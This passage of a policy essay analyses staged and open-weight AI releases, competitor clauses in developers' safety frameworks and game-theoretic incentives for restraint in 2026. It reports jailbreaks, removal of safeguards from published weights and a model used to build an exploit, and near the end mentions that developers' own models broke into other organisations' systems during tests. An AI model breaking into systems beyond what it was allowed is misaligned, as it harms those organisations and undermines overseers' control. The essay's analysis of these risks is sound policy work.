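A developer can often make such a repair without withdrawing the model. Withdrawal is more useful when the developer doesn't yet know how to fix a problem or how serious it is. To make these decisions less arbitrary, Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for rating jailbreaks. The scale would score how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. Amazon's jailbreak would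 score low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests are right.

Closed models can have much worse weaknesses. The Next Web reports that the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which unlock a range of harmful behaviour, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. xAI and Google can at least repair the versions they host, though this control only helps if they use it.

### What Z.ai gave up with GLM-5.3

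In the two weeks between announcing GLM-5.3 and publishing its weights, Z.ai tested and strengthened the model's safeguards while selected security partners used the model. According to the reporters Baptista and Chen, Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks.

Of a model's safeguards, only the safety training is part of the weights, so someone who runs a private copy can leave out the screening and monitoring. Within days of GLM-5.3's release, people were also sharing versions that no longer refused harmful requests.

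The original model's safeguards were weak too. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues got past them 64% to 100% of the time, using simple techniques that failed against Claude's safeguards. Those figures come from a competitor. Even if Z.ai built much better safeguards, it could impose them only on its own service.

The delay could still have prevented harm if the tests had led Z.ai to cancel or postpone publication. But Z.ai had announced the two-week period at the start, and it isn't clear what result would have made the company wait longer. Two weeks was also too short for most defenders, given that a typical Firefox fix took 19 days just to reach users.

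The delay apparently didn't cover the whole model family either. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai released the weights of the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash while those of the full model were still due. Anthropic's researchers later used GLM-5.3-Flash to build a Chrome exploit for about $20. A developer that delays its largest model for safety reasons should probably test its smaller ones just as carefully before releasing them.

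By 6 September, Z.ai's model page on Hugging Face showed 410,074 downloads in the past month, though the weights had been public for little more than a week. That figure may include many downloads by the same company's computers. Other developers had posted 37 compressed versions, which need less memory, and three retrained ones. Deleting Z.ai's page would not affect the copies people had already made.

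A developer still has some weaker options. Tse and colleagues suggest watching publicly hosted versions and looking for patterns of misuse on similar closed models. Hosting platforms can check users' identities or monitor what they do. Developers can also put a hidden fingerprint in the weights to help trace modified copies, though people can remove the fingerprint with some effort.

A licence can forbid harmful uses, but it is hard to enforce. For example, Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but people allegedly used them for Chinese military purposes (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025, *Beyond the Binary*).

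| Problem after release | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Someone finds a jailbreak | Change the safeguards for all users | Publish a new version that users can ignore |
| A criminal is using the model | Ban the account and keep the records | Often impossible to see |
| Tests reveal a dangerous ability | Limit it to vetted users | Warn defenders |
| A government orders a withdrawal | Shut off access | Remove official copies and ask hosts to do the same |

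Being unable to recall a model matters more for some models than for others. Anyone can still download GPT-2, but it is not a concern. A published model stays dangerous only while defences against it are weak. GLM-5.3 should become less useful to attackers as defenders fix the flaws it can find, although that could take years for equipment that rarely receives updates. A model that helped people make a biological weapon could stay dangerous for much longer, because vaccines and other defences take a long time to develop.

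### The value of keeping a choice open

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, considers whether to irreversibly develop a natural area when nobody yet knows how valuable it would be to preserve it. If better information will arrive later, developing the land now has an added disadvantage, because people lose the chance to act on that information. This is true even if the decision-maker cares only about the average result and not about risk.

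To apply this to model weights with invented numbers, suppose a full release would bring benefits worth 10 in each of two periods. There is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous, in which case a full release would also cause harm worth 100. The expected value of an immediate full release is 20 − 10, or 10.

The developer could instead begin with a limited stage that brings benefits of only 6 but reveals any danger before it causes harm. If the model is safe, the developer releases it fully in the second period and gains another 10. If it is dangerous, the developer stops. The expected value is 6 + (0.9 × 10), or 15.

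Most of this value comes from learning. If the developer learned nothing from the first stage and went ahead anyway, staging would be worth only 6, which is 4 less than an immediate release. Learning about the danger in time adds 9, because the developer avoids an expected harm of 10 but gives up an expected benefit of 1 from the second period.

Now suppose there is a probability q that a rival irreversibly releases the same capability, whatever the developer finds. If the rival does release it and it is dangerous, the harm of 100 occurs even if the developer holds back.

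| | Model is safe (90%) | Model is dangerous (10%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate full release | 20 | −80 | 10 |
| Staging, rival doesn't release | 16 | 6 | 15 |
| Staging, rival releases | 16 | −94 | 5 |

The expected value of staging is therefore 15 − 10q. Staging is better than immediate release if q is below 0.5 and worse if q is above 0.5. So a developer can have good reason to stage a release even if there is a 40% chance that a rival will make its caution useless.

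The result depends on several assumptions:

- The first stage always reveals the danger in time. If it does so only 80% of the time, staging is worth 13.2 without a rival. If it does so less than about 44% of the time, immediate release is better.
- The rival's release causes the same harm as the developer's would, and a second release of the same capability adds no more. If attackers could do more damage with both models, staging would keep some of its advantage even when q is high.
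- The developer's choice doesn't affect q. In reality, a delay could encourage a rival to wait or give it a reason to hurry.
- The rival's release doesn't change the benefits. If it takes the developer's customers during the first stage, staging costs the developer more, though users may lose nothing.
- A full release can't be undone.

The result depends heavily on the last assumption. Suppose the developer offers the model to everyone through its own service and can withdraw it after a fifth of the harm has occurred. If the model is dangerous, the result is a benefit of 10 and a harm of 20 instead of a harm of 100. The expected value rises to 17, which is better than staging. A developer that intends to publish weights therefore has more need for a small first stage than one that can withdraw its model quickly.

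The example also treats a rival's release as all or nothing. In practice, the rival often releases its model some months later, and that delay can prevent some harm. In those cases, subtracting the full 10q understates the benefit of staging. For hacking, the chance that somebody eventually publishes a comparable model is now close to 100%, so the main benefit of waiting is that it gives defenders time.

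### Why one mistaken release is enough

The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg describe a related problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). Suppose several people with good intentions can each take an action that affects everyone, and each judges whether it would do more good than harm. Some will be too optimistic and others too pessimistic. Because any one of them can act alone, the most optimistic person determines whether the action happens, so it happens more often than it should.

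Suppose five developers have the same dangerous model, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding to publish its weights. The chance that all five avoid the mistake is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the chance that at least one publishes is 41%. With ten developers, it would be 65%. Once a developer publishes the weights, the others can't recall them, and neither can that developer if it changes its mind.

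In the option-value example, q would be about 34% for a developer with four such rivals. Staging would be worth about 11.6, still more than an immediate release. With seven rivals, q would be 52% and staging would no longer be worth more. One developer's caution becomes less valuable as more companies can build the same model, even if each is usually careful.

The developers' mistakes may not be independent. If all five rely on the same flawed test, they could all publish or all hold back, and the chance of a wrongful release would be closer to 10% than 41%. But having more developers would not protect against that shared error.

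Real developers also have different goals, so two of them may reach different decisions without either making a mistake. Özcan and colleagues compare Anthropic's Opus 4 with DeepSeek's open-weight R1. Anthropic warned of potentially high risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons with Opus 4. R1, which DeepSeek published with few restrictions, did better than Opus 4 on general benchmarks after an update in May 2025. The comparison shows how far companies' practices differ. It doesn't establish that publishing R1 was a mistake, because general benchmarks don't measure how much a model helps with weapons.

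Bostrom and his co-authors recommend that people in this position defer more to the group's judgement. For developers, that could mean sharing test results before releasing a model and waiting if most other developers consider it too dangerous. But the group may be wrong, and established companies that sell closed models could exaggerate the danger of a free competitor.

Shared standards can reduce risk more than one company's extreme caution. If one of the five developers reduced its chance of a mistake to zero, the overall chance would fall only from 41% to 34%. If better tests halved the chance for all five, it would fall to 23%.

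### What users gain from permanence

Users have good reasons to want models that nobody can take back. AISI points out that organisations can run an open-weight model without sending data to its developer, and can build on it knowing that the developer can't change or discontinue it. A hospital could analyse patient records without sending them to an outside company, and a scientist could repeat an experiment years later with the same model.

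The National Law Review warned that the Fable 5 suspension might disrupt companies that had built the model into their internal tools or customer services. The order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. A business in Brazil or Germany could reasonably conclude that depending on an American closed model is risky, since the US government can end its access within days. Anthropic kept its older models available, but customers may have had to change their systems at short notice to use them.

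Open weights also helped Hugging Face investigate the July breach. It used GLM-5.2 because closed US models blocked its requests for help. Material from a real attack can look much like a request to carry one out, so a closed model's safeguards may block both.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the safety non-profit SaferAI thinks this is overstated, and that developers "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". In SaferAI's tests, GLM-5.2 didn't refuse any tasks involving offensive hacking or potentially dangerous biology. The model was useful to Hugging Face because it didn't refuse requests, but that would help an attacker just as much.

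Hugging Face could also have used a closed model if the model's developer had approved the company in advance for this kind of work. Approval would have prevented the refusals, but Hugging Face would still have had to send sensitive evidence to another company. If that company had been OpenAI, the evidence would have gone to the developer whose agents had caused the breach. Many smaller organisations will not have applied for approval before an attack begins, and they can't wait for it during one.

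Open weights also benefit researchers. Tse and colleagues note that some work on how models function internally requires the weights, and that communities can adapt the models to languages that commercial developers neglect.

Most of these benefits don't require developers to publish their most capable models immediately. Hugging Face used a model that was already public, and GLM-5.2 was months behind the leading closed models. A hospital that needs a stable tool may not mind if it is half a year old. Defenders who need to match the latest attackers lose more from a delay, but vetted access can help them in the meantime.

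### Staged routes to open weights

A developer that wants these benefits can still approach publication in steps. Tse and colleagues recommend sorting models into three zones. A model is green, and can be fully published, if its risk would be acceptable even after someone modified it. A yellow model needs a restricted or staged release, and a red one must stay unpublished until further work lowers the risk. If a developer discovers that a model is red only after publishing its weights, it has to rely on measures by hosting platforms, defenders and others.

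They also argue that stricter measures should apply at a lower level of capability if the developer plans to publish the weights. This makes sense because the developer has to judge everything that skilled people could make the model do, not just how it behaves with its original safeguards. The gap between how dangerous a model is with those safeguards and how dangerous skilled people could make it tends to grow as models get larger.

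The developer can run the model as a closed service before publishing its weights. This reveals accidents and some forms of misuse while the developer can still withdraw the model. But users of a hosted service can't change the weights, so the developer learns little about what people will do with a private copy. Developers need to test that separately by trying to make the model as dangerous as possible, as OpenAI did before it published gpt-oss. The service period should end when the model meets set conditions, regardless of any announced date.

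**Tiered access.** Özcan and colleagues propose letting only verified researchers download some models, much as the UK Biobank controls access to medical data. But one leaked copy can spread worldwide, as happened with Meta's LLaMA. A sandboxed service would be safer because researchers could experiment without receiving the weights, though they would have less freedom. Someone would also have to pay for the computers, check applicants and watch for misuse. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier, so most of the world would never get access to them.

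The developer can filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Tse and colleagues consider this one of the most durable protections. In recent studies, models trained on filtered data resisted later attempts to make them dangerous far better than models given safeguards after training, and they did just as well on unrelated tasks. By contrast, methods meant to make a trained model forget dangerous knowledge often hide it instead, and researchers have undone some of the best ones with very little further training.

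Filtering training data is most promising for dangers that depend on specialised knowledge, such as biological weapons. But it can't stop a user from supplying the missing information, for instance through a search tool, and researchers don't yet know exactly which material produces which abilities. Filtering would probably do less against hacking. GLM-5.3 became better at exploits through later training, which included practice at finding software flaws. Removing hacking manuals from the original training data would not necessarily have prevented that, and removing everything related to software would have ruined a model meant for programmers.

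Some researchers are trying to train models so that dangerous abilities sit in separate parts, which the developer can leave out when it publishes the rest. A company could then keep the part with hacking abilities on its own servers for vetted defenders and release a useful general model for anyone to download. So far, researchers have shown this only with small models.

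## Does one developer's caution spread, or does the least cautious set the standard?

Several leading companies' safety policies allow them to do less if a rival does less. In 2026, however, they mostly chose longer testing and narrower releases. Each company had its own reasons for caution, so it is hard to tell how much they influenced one another. They also have little obligation to continue if a rival stops.

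### What the competitor clauses allow

A competitor clause is a passage in a company's safety framework that lets it lower its safeguards when a rival's comparable model has weaker ones. In October 2025, Williams and colleagues counted thirteen organisations with published frameworks. At least six (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) took competitors' models into account when judging their own risks, some more openly than others.

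OpenAI's clause is the most detailed. It appears in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2*, from April 2025, and applies when another developer has a model with High or Critical capability but no comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then require less of its own models in the same area, such as hacking or biology, on five conditions:

- It has rigorously confirmed that this has happened.
- It judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
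- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.
- It shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival means little if the rival's model is open-weight. Users can strip the safeguards from such a model, so almost any safeguard on a closed model is more protective. The level of protection then depends almost entirely on OpenAI's judgement about overall risk.

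In May, OpenAI (2026) still called its Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By August the company was rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, so its conditions may change.

Anthropic has already changed its approach. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptably low. But if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own. It would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. The first version, from 2023, had reserved lowering safeguards for an "extreme emergency" and for cases where Anthropic had consulted the authorities.

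Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), rewritten in February and updated in July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from stricter measures that it recommends to the whole industry but won't promise to follow alone. The plans that don't depend on rivals are substantial. For example, Anthropic says it will maintain or improve its current protections on models that could help people with basic scientific training make known biological or chemical weapons.

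The company's commitments on the stricter measures depend on its competitors:

- If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close to one, it will delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lapses once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay if necessary.
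- If a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

A model counts as "highly capable" here only if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. A model that is dangerous only because it writes good exploits would not trigger the first two commitments.

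Anthropic used to promise safety with an exception for careless rivals, but it now promises the strictest measures only if its rivals are also careful or are far behind. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reported that Anthropic would no longer stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable one. This simplifies the policy a little, because Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, which is much weaker than a promise to pause.

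Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 has a narrower clause, mainly about security to protect model weights from theft. The company may lower the security it recommends for a model that is not meaningfully more capable than publicly available ones with weaker security. The framework also says that some measures lose much of their social value unless the whole industry adopts them. An earlier version went further and said that Google DeepMind's adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

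Under Meta's framework of February 2025, a model reaches the critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without "this particular model", so its rating depends on what other models can do. If two companies apply this test to equally capable models, the second to release can always argue that the first already makes the catastrophe possible. Once both models are public, neither is critical, even if withdrawing both would prevent the catastrophe. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) records that Meta promises to stop development only if a model reaches this threshold and the company can't reduce the risk.

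OpenAI avoids this problem in biology by using a fixed baseline. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements, places a model at the second of three danger levels if it gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. A rival's release can't lower a model's danger level under this test, although it may still affect which safeguards OpenAI applies.

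| Company and version | What a rival's model can change |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safeguards may fall, but must stay above the rival's |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Promises to delay apply only with a significant lead or equally careful rivals |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Recommended security may fall |
| Meta, February 2025 | The model may no longer count as a critical risk |

Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has used such a clause. Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that the situation it was preparing for, in which one developer pauses while careless rivals continue, "has not yet arisen". OpenAI has promised to announce any change, and its announcements since the summer have been about tightening safeguards. The passages that Williams and colleagues quote from Google DeepMind and Meta contain no similar promise, so either company could use its clause without the public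 noticing.

### Could a company show that the conditions are met?

Williams and colleagues divide the reasoning behind a competitor clause into three steps. The company has to establish that the rival's model is dangerous enough, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase total risk.

It is difficult for a company to assess the capabilities of even its own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied stronger safeguards without having determined whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. A rival's closed model is harder to assess because published scores may be incomplete or exaggerated, or may come from a different test set-up. If a company overestimates the rival's model, it may lower its own safeguards even though attackers have no real substitute for its model.

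A company can also underestimate a rival's safeguards because it can't see all of them. The rival may not reveal, for instance, how it monitors accounts or what it removed from the training data. Developers use different methods that may work equally well, and most seem to lack a rigorous way to measure even their own safeguards.

Open-weight models make both of these steps much easier. Anyone can download such a model, test it and see how easily its safeguards can be removed, so the clauses are easiest to invoke against these models.

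But GLM-5.3 is still well behind Mythos 5 at the last step, writing exploits, so an attacker would gain from access to the stronger model. OpenAI could perhaps cite GLM-5.3 as a reason to relax its safeguards on an older model such as GPT-5.5, but it could not reasonably do so for GPT-6 Astra, which is much more capable. Even if two models are equally capable, attackers may benefit from using both, and accidents increase with the number of users.

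The frameworks don't explain how companies would carry out these three steps. If a company got each step right 80% of the time, and its mistakes were independent, it would get all three right only 51% of the time. Its mistakes would probably also be biased. Williams and colleagues warn that a company under competitive pressure may overrate its own safeguards and underrate its rivals', and both errors make it easier to justify doing less.

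### The race to the bottom

The more serious objection is that such clauses could lower standards across the industry even if every company assessed its rivals perfectly, because the least careful developer sets the standard when each developer compares itself with a less careful one.

Suppose the safeguards of three developers block 90%, 80% and 50% of harmful requests. The first two have a clause like OpenAI's, and the third has no safety policy. If the first two judge that total risk would barely change, each may let its safeguards fall to just above 50%. If the third developer then drops to 20%, the others may lower theirs again. The clause requires them to stay more protective than the third developer, but it still lets them weaken their safeguards after that developer does.

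Other industries tend to use a better comparison. A principle in European transport regulation requires a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. Their closest parallel to the competitor clauses comes from biological research, where one more laboratory studying a virus may add little risk if several already do, but those laboratories work under strict regulation.

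A gradual decline is also possible, since many small increases in risk can add up. Anthropic has partly addressed this by publishing regular risk reports, which assess the overall risk and the risk its models add, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. If Anthropic concludes that its model adds little to a total that is already too high, it has to say so. This warns governments but doesn't oblige anyone to act.

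Companies that lower their safeguards may face lawsuits. As in the asbestos mines example, a court might hold a company liable even if the harm would have happened without it. Williams and colleagues add that a company is in an especially weak position if it recognised a risk and took measures against it, then weakened those measures because a competitor had weakened its own. It could hardly claim that the harm was unforeseeable. They don't offer a full legal analysis, and nobody knows how courts would treat such a case.

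Announcing a reduction, as OpenAI has promised to do, would create this kind of record. That may discourage the company from using its clause, or from announcing that it has. Developers of closed models also face greater liability, because they hold records that could link their models to a crime.

### The companies' defence

Google DeepMind replies that safeguards achieve little if other developers don't share them, and OpenAI says that a careless rival would limit how far its own safeguards could reduce risk. For misuse, this repeats the argument that people can get the same capabilities elsewhere, but it is a poor reason to relax safeguards against accidents.

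Anthropic's 2025 clause could apply when a rival was merely about to pass a threshold, and OpenAI's covers models that a rival has developed but not released. Either clause could therefore let a developer loosen its safeguards before attackers can use the rival's model. In the invented example of 100 break-ins a month, removing the gate one month before the substitute appears would allow 80 more break-ins.

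Anthropic also argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models and to benefit the public. This argument assumes that a developer that falls behind can't easily catch up, which depends on how long it pauses. The strongest closed developers have recently trailed each other by up to about three months, so a developer should be able to catch up after a six-week delay, but might not after a year's pause.

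The argument also assumes that caution mostly costs a company business. Williams and colleagues point out that a reputation for safety can attract customers and staff, protect a company after an accident, and give it more say over future regulation. Nobody has measured whether these benefits outweigh the sales a company loses by waiting.

### When restraint pays

Two developers, A and B, have equally dangerous models. Each can limit access to its model or release it widely immediately. The numbers below are invented and combine each company's profit with whatever harm it pays for or cares about. A's result comes first in each pair.

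| | B restrains | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A releases | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Developer A does better by restraining if B restrains (4 against 3) and by releasing if B releases (2 against 0). Each developer wants to do what the other does, so both may restrain or both may release, and both prefer the outcome in which both restrain.

A's choice depends on how likely it thinks B is to show restraint. If that probability is p, restraint is worth 4p to A on average and release is worth 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p. Restraint is better only if p is above two thirds. A developer that is willing to wait may therefore release because it doubts its rival will wait.

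Restraint is harder to sustain with more rivals. If developer A has four rivals, each with an independent 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all four do is 66%. If a single release is enough to spoil the benefit of restraint, A should release, even though each rival will probably hold back.

Now suppose releasing alone is worth 5, for instance because the first company to release wins customers who stay for years. Whatever B does, A then does better by releasing. It gets 5 instead of 4 if B waits, and 2 instead of 0 if B releases. The same is true of B, so both release and get 2, although both would have got 4 by waiting. Trust doesn't solve this problem, because A would release even if it were certain B would wait.

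Repeated launches can encourage restraint. A gains 1 by releasing alone today, but it loses 2 at each later launch if B stops holding back in response. This gives A a good reason to keep waiting, provided it cares about later launches and each company can see what the other has done. That reason no longer holds if one company expects a single launch to give it a permanent lead.

A penalty for early release can also change the outcome. If the law lowers the payoff of any company that releases early by 2, the payoff from releasing alone falls from 5 to 3, and the payoff from releasing together falls from 2 to 0. Restraint is then better for A if there is any chance that B will restrain, and no worse if B releases. But if the penalty applies only to A, because B is in another country, B still gains by releasing, and A gets 0 whether it releases or restrains.

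The table makes restraint by a single developer look worse than it has sometimes been. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview in April and kept the restriction even though OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public that month. Anthropic could still sell its other models, and the restricted model improved its standing with large companies and governments.

Anthropic's conditional commitments fit a situation where each developer wants to match the other. If two companies each promise to be careful when the other is, both can keep the promise by being careful, but they can also keep it while doing less if each is waiting for evidence about the other. Anthropic's promise to match its rivals' safety measures applies only when it has strong evidence about all competitors with highly capable models, so one secretive company is enough to suspend it.

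People disagree about whether the February rewrite made cooperation harder. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on, which makes it harder for companies and governments to trust one another. He still thinks the company was right to admit openly that it would not keep those promises. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led the rewrite replies that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its commitments if others didn't make similar ones, but accepts that the company was responsible for giving many people the impression that it would pause alone.

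A rival that had read Anthropic's old policy carefully would not have counted on the company to pause unconditionally, so rewriting the policy may have damaged trust less among developers than among the public. But if a company can rewrite a commitment when competition becomes intense, others have little reason to take a risk on it. Mowshowitz cites Peter Wildeford's view that voluntary self-governance has largely failed if Anthropic doesn't follow its own recommendations for the industry even while it is ahead.

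### Did Glasswing make others more careful?

Within about a week of Anthropic's announcement of Project Glasswing, OpenAI restricted access to its own hacking model, GPT-5.4-Cyber. Google also limited access to a hacking model, and in August Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks. The order of these events is weak evidence that a norm was spreading. A company can decide within a week who may use a finished model, but it can hardly train the model and set up a vetting programme in that time, so OpenAI had probably been planning a restricted release already.

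The companies may simply have found similar dangers in similar models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI paused work on Astra that didn't meet its stricter security requirements, because its own tests could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI was applying a framework it had first published in December 2023, and it had taken a similar approach to biology in 2025, so it didn't need Anthropic's example to do this.

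Scarce computing capacity could also explain a limited release, since a company that can't serve everyone has to choose its customers. But it doesn't explain why OpenAI lets some users do things that it doesn't let others do with the same model. It also doesn't explain Z.ai's delay, because people who download the weights run the model on their own computers.

Restricting a model as too dangerous for the public also advertises how good it is. Publicity is a more convincing motive when the developer gives up little by restricting the model. Z.ai gave up very little with its two-week delay, which brought it favourable attention. OpenAI gave up more when it cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, and its stated reason, that the model had fallen short on safety and alignment, was not good publicity.

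Government pressure probably explains part of what the American companies did. In June the US government approved the first partners for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 preview, and a government order led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. After that, any American developer had reason to expect trouble if it released a strong hacking model without first consulting the government.

Z.ai's delay is the most plausible case among the 2026 releases of one developer imitating another's caution, because the US government could not simply order the delay and a lack of computing capacity doesn't explain it. But Z.ai was also working with Concordia AI on its own safety framework, and that work may have mattered more than Anthropic's example.

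There is better evidence that developers influence each other's written policies than their individual releases. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published its own three months later. METR, a research organisation that had proposed the idea, records that sixteen companies agreed to write one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and that four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve had published theirs. Nine of the twelve included conditions for halting deployment, and eight for halting development. Mowshowitz, who is otherwise critical, credits Anthropic with getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to develop frameworks, and notes that laws in California and New York later adopted the idea.

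OpenAI restricted Astra on the basis of its framework, so Anthropic's example may have made OpenAI more careful in 2026. That influence would have come through a document from 2023 rather than Glasswing.

The exceptions spread along with the policies. Anthropic broadened its competitor clause in October 2024. By April 2025, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI had all published frameworks that referred in some way to other companies' models or existing tools. They may have arrived at the idea separately, since they all faced the same competition, but the timing is as much evidence that exceptions spread as that caution does.

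### The delays of November 2026

The clearest recent test came on 30 November. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that Anthropic had postponed pre-training its next model from November until at least January. The company also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, and introduced a 14-day wait before using a newly trained model for research on future ones.

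Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said no safety incident had caused the delay. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had already moved from improving models' capabilities to work such as safety and monitoring, and that more than 100 other employees were following. Smaller research projects continued. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January.

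Anthropic therefore chose to pause nine months after it stopped promising to, and eleven days after its shares began trading, when investors had an obvious interest in its next model. This counts against the view that the rewrite was only a way to avoid costly precautions. But the company set the conditions itself and can end the pause whenever it likes.

A few hours later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published a statement proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. The statement supported slower development in principle but did not match Anthropic's delay. OpenAI had already slowed down in its own way, however. On 18 November, it said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it was pacing the development and release of its models, including by pausing some internal training and holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. It now requires a safety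 review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to customers.

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September, so Anthropic may have been following OpenAI as much as leading it. Both companies were also responding to discoveries since July that their own models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. A serious accident can make several companies cautious without any of them copying another.

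### What could make restraint common?

Amodei doubts that voluntary steps are enough and says only a law can ensure that companies comply widely, according to UA.News. He wants US federal legislation to require risk assessments before each new training run and before internal use. Government agencies or licensed independent organisations would test the models, and a regulator could ban the release of any that were too dangerous. Outside experts would also work inside each company, with the same access as employees, to check that it followed the rules.

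Anthropic would benefit from such a law because its competitors would have to bear costs it already bears. Smaller companies might find the requirements much harder to meet. But this self-interest doesn't make the argument wrong. In the payoff table, a company that gains by releasing alone can still sincerely prefer a rule that makes both companies wait, because each company gets 4 with the rule and 2 without it.

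The US government can delay a release informally, as it apparently did with GPT-5.6. Informal pressure works quickly and can apply to several American companies at once, but nobody knows in advance what will trigger it or how to satisfy it. The order against Fable 5, for example, followed a jailbreak that Anthropic considered minor. Because companies can't predict what the government will require of their rivals, informal pressure gives them little of the assurance they need.

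Existing laws are more predictable but leave companies a lot of freedom. METR notes that California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. This makes it harder for them to abandon a promise quietly. But each company writes its own framework, so a company whose framework has a competitor clause could presumably lower its safeguards and still comply.

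The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to define measurable levels of risk, based at least on what their models can do. It is less clear about competitors. Williams and colleagues read it as letting a company consider open-weight models when deciding how well to protect its own weights against theft. This is sensible if the models are equally capable, because a thief could download an open-weight model instead. It is uncertain whether a company may use the same reasoning to weaken its safeguards against misuse or accidents. The EU could remove much of the pressure to lower standards by ruling this out.

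OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet both the Californian and the European requirements. Its basic rule is that OpenAI does not deploy a model without further measures if the remaining risk is above an acceptable level, and the rule doesn't mention rivals. A standard like this could stop a race to the bottom, though OpenAI still decides which risks are acceptable.

The White House accord of September 2026 is weaker because it is voluntary. Anthropic and several other leading American companies agreed with President Trump to police their own models, but a company that suspects its rivals of breaking the agreement cannot make them comply. The accord may still help if companies publish enough for others to see whether they are keeping their word, because each is more willing to wait when it can check that the others are waiting. Scripps News reports that Amodei's November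 proposals went further by requiring outside testing and covering models that companies use only internally.

None of these measures binds a Chinese developer that publishes its weights from China. American and European rules could restrict access to the strongest closed models, which would still reduce accidents and some misuse, but they could not stop Z.ai or Moonshot from publishing a substitute a few months later. In the payoff table, this is the case where the penalty applies only to A.

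The dialogue between the United States and China could eventually help, but talks alone don't change what either country's companies gain by releasing first. An agreement about open weights would be easier to verify than one about secret training runs, because everyone can see when a company publishes a model and can test it afterwards. But a country can only discover a violation once the weights are public, when nobody can take them back. The two governments would therefore have to agree on tests to run before publication, and each would have to trust the other's results or let outside experts check them.
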